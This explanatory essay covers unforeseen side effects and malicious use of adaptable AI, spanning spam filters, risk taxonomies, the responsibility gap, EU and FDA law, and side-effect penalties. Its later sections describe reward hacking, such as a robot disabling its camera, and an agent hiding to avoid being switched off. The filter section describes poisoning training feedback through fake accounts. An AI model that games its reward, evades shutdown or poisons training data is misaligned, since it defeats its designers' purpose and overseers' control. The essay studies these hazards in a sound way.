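# Unforeseen side effects and malicious use of adaptable AI systems as near-term risks

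## Adaptable algorithms and the two ways they do harm

An adaptable algorithm is a computer program whose behaviour depends on data, feedback or experience as well as on rules its makers wrote. Examples include spam filters, credit-scoring models, chatbots and the software that picks the next video on a website. Such programs can do harm without having general intelligence. Some of the harm comes from effects their makers did not foresee, and some from people who use the programs to hurt others. Warnings about unforeseen effects go back to at least 1960. Researchers still disagree about how much attention either danger deserves compared with the possible dangers of machines that equal or surpass people at almost everything.

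### How a program adapts

A programmer can, for example, build a spam filter from a fixed rule, such as "block every message that contains the word *prize*", which stays the same until someone edits it. An adaptable filter instead learns from thousands of messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. Its makers also choose an objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts a system to increase or decrease. Here the objective is the error between the filter's guesses and the users' marks, which training reduces.

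In one common design, the filter gives every word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score *s*, then converts the score into a probability of spam, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). When a user marks a message as spam or legitimate, the filter changes the weight of each word in that message by *η*(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for a legitimate message, and *η* sets the size of the step. The weights therefore change a lot after a confident wrong guess and only slightly after a nearly correct one.

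Suppose that *prize* has a weight of 1.2, *invoice* has a weight of 0.3, all other words are fixed at zero, and the filter junks any message with a spam probability above 0.7. A message with both words scores 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the filter junks it. The recipient, who runs a raffle and was expecting the invoice, marks the message as legitimate. With a step size of 0.5, both weights fall by 0.41. The next message with the same two words scores 0.68, which gives a probability of 0.66, and reaches the inbox. No programmer wrote a rule about invoices for prizes, but the filter will now also let through a fraudster's message with those two words.

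Large AI models adapt on the same principle, with far more numbers. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how training adjusts the strength of the connections between layers of simple processing units so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The model learns patterns that nobody coded by hand. An engineer can print out a spam filter's word list and see how last week's mail changed it. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the inner workings of large models remain poorly understood, and developers have to rely heavily on tests of behaviour.

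### Four occasions on which behaviour changes

Adaptation happens at several points in a system's life, and different people are in charge at each.

The first stage is original training, which may take minutes for a small spam filter. For a leading general-purpose model, Bengio and colleagues report that initial training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. The developer then refines the model with human feedback and other methods. Precautions are easiest to take during original training because the developer chooses the data and the objective and can test the product before release.

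A later owner can then fine-tune the system, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A hospital might buy a filter and train it on its own correspondence. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger models. They also cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for passing the reasoning skills of one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to another. A developer that has published a model's weights for download cannot recall them, and later owners can remove the safeguards more easily. The original maker's tests apply to a version that the new owner no longer uses.

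Many systems also keep changing after deployment. A spam filter may retrain every night on that day's "report spam" clicks. Developers of large models collect user feedback, fine-tune the models again, and connect them to databases of recent facts to avoid repeating the full initial training. When a system is updated this way, its past outputs affect the new data it receives. For example, users rarely open the junk folder, so the filter seldom receives a correction when it hides a legitimate message.

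Finally, an AI agent can adapt within a single task without any change to its weights. An agent is an AI model connected to a memory and to tools such as a browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent told to clear an inbox might try to delete a folder, receive an error message, store a note of the error and try another method. Each action depends on the steps before it, and no tester can run through every possible sequence in advance. Bengio and colleagues also see a heightened risk in agents because their autonomy gives people less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm.

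### Side effects, malicious use and risk

When a system pursues its objective, any consequence its makers did not intend is a side effect. If the spam filter starts junking a clinic's appointment reminders because they resemble advertising, the missed appointments are a side effect. Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write ten thousand personal-sounding messages.

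A fraudster can also attack the filter's learning process by opening many accounts and marking his own messages as legitimate until the weights shift. This is malicious, but the filter's owner sees only a program that has started to make mistakes. The weights change just as they did after the raffle organiser's honest click. The two kinds of harm differ in intent, which the system's logs may not record.

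Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £10 million both give an expected loss of £10. But few people would treat the two alike, and the smaller probability is much harder to estimate.

Near-term risks come from AI systems that exist now or that need no advance to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary and forecasts of its arrival vary with them. Whether a risk is near-term depends on the system's capability, not the date, so if criminals commit fraud in 2035 with a program no more capable than today's, that is still a near-term risk.

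### Accident or misuse, near or long term

Crossing the two distinctions produces a grid of four cells. Avin (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a lecture at the University of Cambridge, called them "risk quadrants" and filled them with topics such as these:

| | Accident | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Side effects, gaming of the reward, failure under conditions unlike those of training | Automated fraud by e-mail, automated discovery of software flaws, repurposed drones, fake content, poisoned training data |
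| Long term | Highly competent systems whose goals differ from those of the people they serve | Races between rivals, shifts in the distribution of power, ubiquitous surveillance |

Avin named existing work for three of the four cells, while the fourth, long-term malicious use, contained a frowning face. The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", among others, covered near-term accidents. The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which Avin co-wrote, covered near-term malicious use, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered long-term accidents.

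In the lecture's scenario for a near-term accident, a large technology company wants to distribute computing tasks better among its machines. It trains a scheduler by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for desirable outputs. Here the reward depends on how soon tasks run, with extra weight for high-priority tasks. The scheduler performs well in tests, and the company puts it into service. A few months later memory runs short, and an infrastructure engineer switches the system from a fixed capacity to one that balances the load. A feedback loop now drives the scheduler to start more and more learning tasks of its own, all with very high priority. It is plausible that the fixed capacity had been limiting this loop and that the engineer unknowingly removed the limit. The scenario involves no attacker or unusually intelligent machine. The engineer made a sensible repair but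 could not foresee how the reward would affect the scheduler's behavior under the new setting.

These categories overlap. Avin also listed adversaries among the sources of near-term accidents, with good reason, since a system that accidentally fails on unusual inputs will also fail on those that someone has created deliberately.

### From a checkers program to five classes of risk

The worry about unforeseen effects is nearly as old as machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a checkers program. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews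 its earlier games and works out which weights correspond best to winning, much as a spam filter does with words. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them. Their tactics could be quite unforeseen even though the list of factors was fixed.

Wiener worried about the speed of machines as much as their originality, because people can stop a machine only if they find out in time that it needs stopping. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and sacrifices national survival to win "a nominal victory on points". He concluded that operators who cannot intervene had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine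 is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener did not separate present dangers from distant ones, and within four pages he went from the bottle factory to push-button war and the old prophecy that machines would come to dominate mankind.

AI researchers had made such a distinction by 2008, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng. Separate groups covered the near term, the speculative long term, and law and ethics. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The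 long-term group suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely and returning attention to shorter-term problems. It still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. The near-term group discussed criminals and hostile governments that might build malware able to learn about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case at the time.

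In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had not considered action highly urgent. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz meanwhile turned the exercise into a standing programme at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which publishes a report every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) covered the latest report in November 2026. The programme's founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), lists both criminal uses of AI and loss of control among its topics.

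A year later Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, asked computer scientists to concentrate on near-term challenges and named five classes of risk:

- Bugs, i.e., programming errors in AI software. Systems built by machine learning add a difficulty, because engineers struggle to guarantee good behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw.
- Cyberattacks on AI systems, including manipulation of the training data.
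- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the fable (which Wiener had used too) of the boy who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. A passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour.
- Shared autonomy, where control passes quickly between a machine and a person who has not been following closely. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents after pilots took over from autopilots.
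- Socioeconomic effects on jobs, wages and the distribution of wealth.

The cyberattack class covers attacks on AI systems. The list does not include attacks carried out with AI, although the 2009 panel had discussed them and Horvitz had written about them only a year before.

Dietterich and Horvitz held that a runaway chain of self-improvement ran counter to what was then known about the limits that computational complexity sets to learning and reasoning, but they allowed that self-design might bring significant jumps in competence. They wanted research on loss of control to continue even if computer scientists judged the risk very small and far in the future. They also remarked that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets need not be particularly intelligent to be dangerous.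 On this view, the speeding car and the superintelligence go wrong in much the same way but differ in likelihood and scale. They estimated the likelihood in 2015, when they saw surprisingly little progress towards general intelligence. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted a dramatic acceleration among the plausible courses to 2030, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself.

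### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal activity with AI-generated content (scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent), manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover loss of control and unreliable behaviour, such as fabricated information and flawed code. Systemic risks arise from how widespread use changes society, including the labour market and people's capacity to make their own informed choices.

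The time axis of the 2018 grid has gone, and loss of control is now listed alongside everyday error. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Malicious use is no longer conjecture, since they found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations.

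Of these categories, the near-term harms of adaptable systems include all malicious use that does not require general intelligence. They also include some malfunctions, such as when a flawed objective leads to unwanted behaviour or a present-day agent does damage that nobody told it to do. Permanent loss of control to machines more capable than people is a long-term risk. Most systemic risks, especially those to the labour market, also fall outside this group. An exception is when a system's outputs change what people do and their behaviour then changes the system.

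The three categories are too narrow in one respect, because they apply only to general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition also covers only risks at the frontier of capability, leaving out matters such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition included. It therefore excludes spam filters, video recommenders and credit-scoring models, though they too adapt to data and can have effects their makers did not foresee.

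## What makes a side effect unanticipated

A side effect is unintended, but it can still be foreseen. Suppose a company tests its spam filter, finds that it junks one in 2,000 legitimate messages, and releases it anyway. The company has foreseen that effect and accepted it. If the filter also junks a clinic's appointment reminders and the company did not expect this, the effect is unanticipated, even though the company could have found it by running a batch of reminders through the filter before release.

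Now suppose that a year later fraudsters start impersonating a small charity. Users report the messages, the filter learns from the reports, and it starts sending the charity's real appeals to the junk folder. No one at the company could have predicted this on the day of release. People often call all three cases "unintended consequences", but the remedies differ. If the company knowingly accepted an effect, the question is whether the tradeoff was fair. If it missed an effect it could have foreseen, it needs better testing. If nobody could have foreseen the effect, the company can only notice it quickly and repair the damage.

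### Why people fail to foresee

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account in 1936, in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He was most interested in organisations, because they usually put their purpose and procedures in writing. A company that trains an AI model does so in an unusually exact form, since it has to express its purpose as an objective. Merton named five sources of failure:

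- Ignorance. Some of it is unavoidable, because small differences in circumstances can change the result. Some is a reasonable choice, because finding things out takes time and money that people need elsewhere.
- Error. People misread the situation or assume that what worked before will work again, like a developer who tests a filter on last year's mail.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest". People want one result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. A firm hurrying to release a product before its rival is in this position.
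- Basic values. People who feel bound to act in a certain way may not think about consequences at all. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of work and thrift, which produced wealth and so undermined the austerity it demanded.
- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted growing misery for workers, and his prediction helped to spur the labour movement that worked against it. In the same way, fraudsters who hear that a filter looks for the word *prize* will stop using it.

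Only some of the ignorance on this list was unavoidable. In most of the other cases, the information was available but people did not look at it.

Merton chose the word "unanticipated" with care in 1936, but in a later book he used it interchangeably with "unintended", and other social scientists followed him. Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that this habit had obscured effects that people expect but do not want, which he called "permitted outcomes". A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects, but she knows about them and weighs them against the benefit. De Zwart's political example was China's one-child policy. By 2010 there were 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, and historical research suggests that officials had foreseen the imbalance and kept it out of public debate. Explaining a permitted outcome requires showing why people went ahead despite expecting it.

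He also thought that the confusion suited many people, since leaders can avoid blame for a harm that everyone assumes they did not expect. *Unintended by Design* similarly argues that talk of "unintended consequences" in technology serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The opposite mistake is to treat any earlier warning as proof that managers expected the harm and accepted it. Someone can find an old memo that warned of almost any disaster, but large organisations receive many warnings, and most come to nothing.

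### A lending algorithm that nobody told to discriminate

In a 2015 interview for Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described a case that tests these distinctions. He imagined many people failing to get loans because an algorithm has found that they use a mainly African-American social network. Nobody involved is "purposely racist", and nobody told the algorithm to consider race.

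Ordinary training could produce this result. Suppose that 8 in 100 past borrowers who used the network failed to repay, compared with 5 in 100 of the others, perhaps because the network users' families had smaller savings. The lender trains the algorithm only to predict who will repay. The algorithm learns to give a negative weight to using the network, because this makes its predictions slightly more accurate. This lowers every user's score, including those of the 92 in 100 who would have repaid. It can happen even if the lender has no data on race, because use of the network acts as a stand-in for it.

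The lender did not intend these refusals. Whether it anticipated them depends on what its staff did before launch, not on the algorithm or the refusals themselves. If they compared refusal rates between groups, saw the gap and launched anyway, they accepted the effect. If they never made the comparison, they missed something they could have found. A lender today would struggle to claim that nobody could have thought of this effect, because Calo described it in a popular magazine more than ten years ago. A lender that does not record its customers' race has a partial excuse, since it must estimate race before it can compare the groups, and the estimates will contain errors.

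Courts often compensate victims by looking for someone at fault, and Calo worried that if nobody is at fault there may be "a lot of victims without perpetrators". This follows only if fault requires intention or actual knowledge. A lender that skips an obvious check may also be at fault for negligence.

### The type of harm or the particular event

Calo foresaw a type of harm, but he could not have named the lender, the social network or the applicants. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how closely the forecast must match what happened.

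*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, presents an argument that foreseeing the type of harm is enough for responsibility. The owner of a self-driving car does not know whether, when or where it will crash, but she knows, or should know, that such cars can hit cyclists. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog raises the difficulty that responsibility may require a more specific forecast than that autonomous cars "sometimes hit people". Specific forecasts are hard to make about a system that keeps changing and does not process information as people do.

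A sensible test of whether a side effect was anticipated is whether the forecast was detailed enough to suggest a precaution. If "something may go wrong" were enough, every harm would count as anticipated, and if the forecast had to include the victim and the time, even an ordinary road accident would be unforeseeable. A lender who has heard that algorithms can find stand-ins for race knows to compare refusal rates, even if the particular stand-in, such as a social network, comes as a surprise. A general warning that algorithms can behave oddly would give the lender nothing to check. By this test, some harms were unforeseeable at first. Until researchers found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior broadly, developers had little reason to test for it.

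Statistical guarantees are of limited help in anticipating side effects. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) examined the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. A program meets this standard if, for any chosen values of *δ* and *ε*, however small, it has a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of learning a rule whose error rate is at most *ε*. The theory assumes that the program can draw enough error-free examples from a fixed source, which is often unrealistic. Even where these assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only how often the program errs, and Marino and Tamburrini pointed out that the rare errors may still be disastrous. The errors may also fall on the same people. If *ε* is 1%, a lending program can meet the standard and still misjudge every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

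Whether someone can foresee a side effect also depends on their role. The developer of a spam filter cannot know what a hospital's letters look like, but it can expect buyers to retrain the filter and can warn them to test it again. The hospital knows its own letters and can run the test, while a patient waiting for a reminder can neither give the warning nor run the test.

### The responsibility gap

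Sometimes, perhaps, nobody can foresee the harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make this common. He began with products that do not learn. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is fair because users know from the operating instructions, written or merely understood, what the product will do.

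His main example of a learning machine was an elevator system in an office tower, which adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the loss is considerable. The argument that nobody is to blame has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose between alternatives.
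2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so its maker and its operator cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. Nobody can supervise all its actions, because it works too fast, has information that the operator lacks, or serves in places without a human expert.
4. Therefore nobody has enough control over these actions.
5. Therefore nobody can justly bear responsibility for them.

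Matthias added that society would not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. The gap would keep widening.

The claim about prediction is most convincing for machines that learn by trial and error. Such a machine has to try actions whose results are uncertain, so it cannot improve without making some mistakes, and a better programmer could not have prevented them. The claim does not fit all of Matthias's examples. One is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Its makers deliberately allowed more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Because they knew about the false alarms, any excuse has to rest on the program's benefits rather than on a failure to foresee the errors.

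One reply to Matthias is that responsibility arises earlier, when someone decides to sell or use the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares that person to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk when she got in. Matthias anticipated this reply in a note, where he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he called this "a different point".

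A manufacturer can foresee a type of harm without being able to predict each instance of it. Matthias describes an elevator system that tries to minimise overall waiting time. If a thousand passengers wait 20 seconds on average, one further wait of 30 minutes raises the average only to about 22 seconds. The manufacturer could therefore have foreseen that the system would occasionally leave someone waiting far too long, and could have added a fixed rule that no one waits longer than five minutes. Drug companies take responsibility for known rates of side effects without knowing which patients will suffer them, which counts against Matthias's view that statistical knowledge is not enough because it cannot guarantee against a particular error. According to the handbook chapter, however, there may still be a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm.

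Marino and Tamburrini instead reject the first step as a general rule. Courts have long made people, including parents, pet owners and factory owners, pay for harm they did not control. Producers pay on the principle that whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. Lawyers call liability without fault "strict liability". Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) surveyed several replies of this kind, including the view that engineers have a professional duty to answer for their machines. She also objected that talk of a gap assumes the technology determines who is responsible, when people can develop new practices for assigning responsibility.

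Strict liability can compensate a victim without establishing that anyone did wrong, and Marino and Tamburrini allow that a lack of control may rule out moral responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener looks for a form of responsibility that remains in such cases. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to walk away, and Kiener concludes that he owes the parents an answer because he caused a type of harm that he had a duty to guard against. After a crash by a self-driving lorry, the engineers, testers, regulators and users would all owe such an answer, so Kiener sees an "abundance" of responsibility rather than a gap. He admits that this abundance is difficult to handle in practice. His rule also depends on a duty to guard against the type of harm, and it is hard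 to see how anyone could have that duty before people know about that type.

Matthias later described the problem in more political terms, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have not waited for the philosophers to agree. The European Union combines duties of foresight with strict liability, while the United States controls in advance how medical AI may change. Several of the European rules are not yet in force:

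| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, definitions | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 |
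| US change plans for medical AI | In law since December 2022, final guidance December 2024 |

The two later dates for the AI Act come from the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026.

The AI Act covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning they can learn and so change while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a credit-scoring model that stays fixed after training can also fall under the Act. Providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. They will also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be malicious. For example, a landlord might use a credit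 score to judge whether a tenant will be noisy.

The standard is therefore what a reasonable provider would have foreseen, even if the actual provider did not foresee it. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and add newly discovered risks to their analysis, so not knowing about a risk at launch excuses them only for a time. If Calo's lender had built its own algorithm, it would struggle to claim that it was surprised, because providers will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

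Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This can happen when police train a crime-prediction program on records from the patrols it directed. Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Another provision lets a system change without a new assessment if the provider described those changes at the first official one.

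The Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation after harm has occurred, extends strict liability to software. A victim has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Matthias, by contrast, had treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

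A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive also covers only death, injury, and loss of private property or data. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that it can save battery power by galloping, and runs into a child. The child's family could claim under the directive if a court found the robot defective. The executive on the 34th floor could not, because his loss was purely financial. Calo's rejected borrowers would have to rely on laws against discrimination.

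The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of a program that detects lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would have to specify which data the maker will use and what accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version meets the plan's requirements, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Changes outside the plan generally need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

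Matthias believed that useful machines would have to learn, and make mistakes, while in use. The FDA allows a device to adapt within limits that people have examined beforehand. But when patients or equipment change in a way the plan does not cover, the manufacturer may have to go back to the agency before the program can adapt.

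## Objectives that leave something out

The makers of Matthias's elevator system would surely have wanted to spare passengers half-hour waits, but their objective, overall waiting time, did not include this goal. Many unforeseen side effects begin this way. An objective must be something a computer can calculate, and it usually covers only part of the developer's purpose. Researchers call such a measurable stand-in a proxy.

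### Why the omitted part suffers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the general argument in a 2014 comment on the website Edge. When an objective includes only some of the variables that an outcome depends on, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. This happens because the variables depend on the same limited time, money or space. If reducing an omitted variable improves the objective even slightly, the system will reduce it as far as it can, because the objective doesn't count the loss.

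A tutoring program might have up to 60 minutes a day with a pupil, spending *x* minutes on arithmetic and *y* on reading. The parents value both, and each extra minute on a subject adds less than the one before, so the value to them is √*x* + √*y*. The program's objective is the pupil's score on an arithmetic test, which rises with √*x*.

| Minutes of arithmetic | Minutes of reading | Objective | Value to the parents |
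|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The best timetable for the parents is 30 minutes each of arithmetic and reading, which they value at 11.0. At first, training the program to improve the test result brings the timetable closer to this, because the program fills idle time with arithmetic. Once no idle time remains, it can improve the test result only by cutting reading time. A developer watching the early stages would see the objective and the parents' satisfaction both rise, and would have no reason to expect satisfaction to fall later.

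Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The argument has limits, and Russell wrote only that the pattern occurs "often". If reading lessons also improved arithmetic results, the program would keep some of them. A weak optimiser may also stop at the second row of the table, where optimising the proxy still does more good than harm.

### Side effects and reward hacking

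*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes two ways a wrong objective can cause accidents. A negative side effect arises when the designer specifies an objective for one task and ignores the rest of the environment, so the objective gives no weight to things that may be harmful to change. Reward hacking arises when an easy solution formally maximises the objective but defeats what the designer meant.

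Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. If it knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, the broken vase is a side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore shuts off its camera, it is hacking the reward. One can tell the two apart by checking whether the robot did its task. The robot that broke the vase still cleaned the office, while the one that shut off its camera earned its full reward and left the office dirty. Both problems can also occur together. A robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour the bleach down the drain, which leaves the floor dirty and wastes the bleach.

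Side effects and reward hacking need different remedies. To prevent side effects, the designer has to add something to the objective about the rest of the world, while preventing reward hacking requires making the measurement harder to exploit.

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average because people have arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so most disruptions will make things worse. They traced reward hacking to several causes. Sensors show a system only part of the world. Complicated programs contain bugs that a system can exploit. A concept such as "clean" may have to be learned by another model, which can make mistakes. A computer has to calculate the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it. In one older case, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, but the algorithm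 produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby PC.

### The robot and the vase

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for each minute it takes. The short route takes 2 minutes, but taking it will break a vase worth 20 points to its owner. The long route takes 4 minutes.

| Route | Robot's reward | Value to the owner | Reward with an impact penalty |
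|---|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 − 20 = −12 | 8 − *λ* |
| Long | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot takes the short route because 8 is more than 6. This saves two minutes and leaves the owner 18 points worse off.

The designer could subtract 20 points for breaking the vase, but only after thinking of the vase, and no designer can list everything in a house that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed a general penalty for changing the environment. In its simplest form, the designer subtracts *λd* from the reward, where *d* measures how much the robot has changed and *λ* sets how heavily this counts. If breaking the vase counts as *d* = 1 and the long route changes nothing, the robot takes the long route when 8 − *λ* is less than 6, which means *λ* must exceed 2.

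That threshold depends on the length of the detour, not on the value of the vase. In another room the long route might take 12 minutes, for a reward of −2, and *λ* would have to exceed 10. If the designer settled on *λ* = 3 after testing the first room, the robot would break the vase in the second, although the owner would still prefer the detour. Setting *λ* to 20 would match the owner's view of the vase in both rooms. But the designer would need to know what the vase is worth to choose that number, and the general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

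A high *λ* can also stop the robot from delivering the parcel, because the delivery is itself a change. Suppose that moving the parcel also adds 1 to *d*, and that a robot that never sets out scores 0. The long route now earns 6 − *λ* and the short route 8 − 2*λ*. The robot delivers the parcel without breaking the vase only if *λ* lies between 2 and 6, and at *λ* = 20 it never sets out.

### What counts as a change

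Much of the later research concerns *d*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separated *d* into a baseline, the state of the world used for comparison, and a measure of how far the actual state departs from that baseline.

One simple measure penalizes the robot if it can no longer get back to the baseline. It fails when the task requires something irreversible. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, which incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases as well adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead counted how many possible states the robot had put out of reach. In the version without discounting for time, if a room has ten possible states and four of them need an intact vase, breaking the vase gives *d* = 0.4, and further damage raises the figure.

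Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this from states to goals. They gave the agent randomly generated goals and penalised each action by how much it changed the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The goals are not written with vases in mind, but breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves one, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to achieve the right one. In a small test where the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, five random goals were enough to stop it from doing so.

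Turner and colleagues made the penalty cover gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from engineers who want to switch it off. By hiding, the agent keeps abilities that it would otherwise lose. But many useful actions also increase what an agent can do, and Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising every difference can impede desirable change more than penalising losses does. When Turner's group set *λ* above 1, the penalty kept the agent from ever finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the exercise and removed every other option, which made the scaled penalty exactly *λ*, so the agent earned 1 − *λ* for success.

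The choice of baseline causes different problems:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The robot prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. |
| The world as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work. It earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back, because without the robot the vase would have broken. |
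| The world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot ignores delayed effects. It opens the door to go to the shop and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase. By then the broken vase is already part of the baseline. |

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna's group found the third baseline the most reliable, once they had added a forecast of what would happen if the robot then stood still. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used the door example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* to show that even this forecast was not enough. The method penalises the robot for opening the door, whether or not the robot closes it afterwards. They recommended instead a comparison with a world in which the robot had followed its default course from the beginning. This gives the robot a reason to close the door, but the same kind of baseline had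 led a robot to put the vase back on the belt. In both cases the robot cancels an effect of its own earlier action. The owner wants this only for the door, and no baseline can determine which effects to cancel without some information about what the owner wants.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. A car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and spilling coffee over the seats changes very little compared with a crash.

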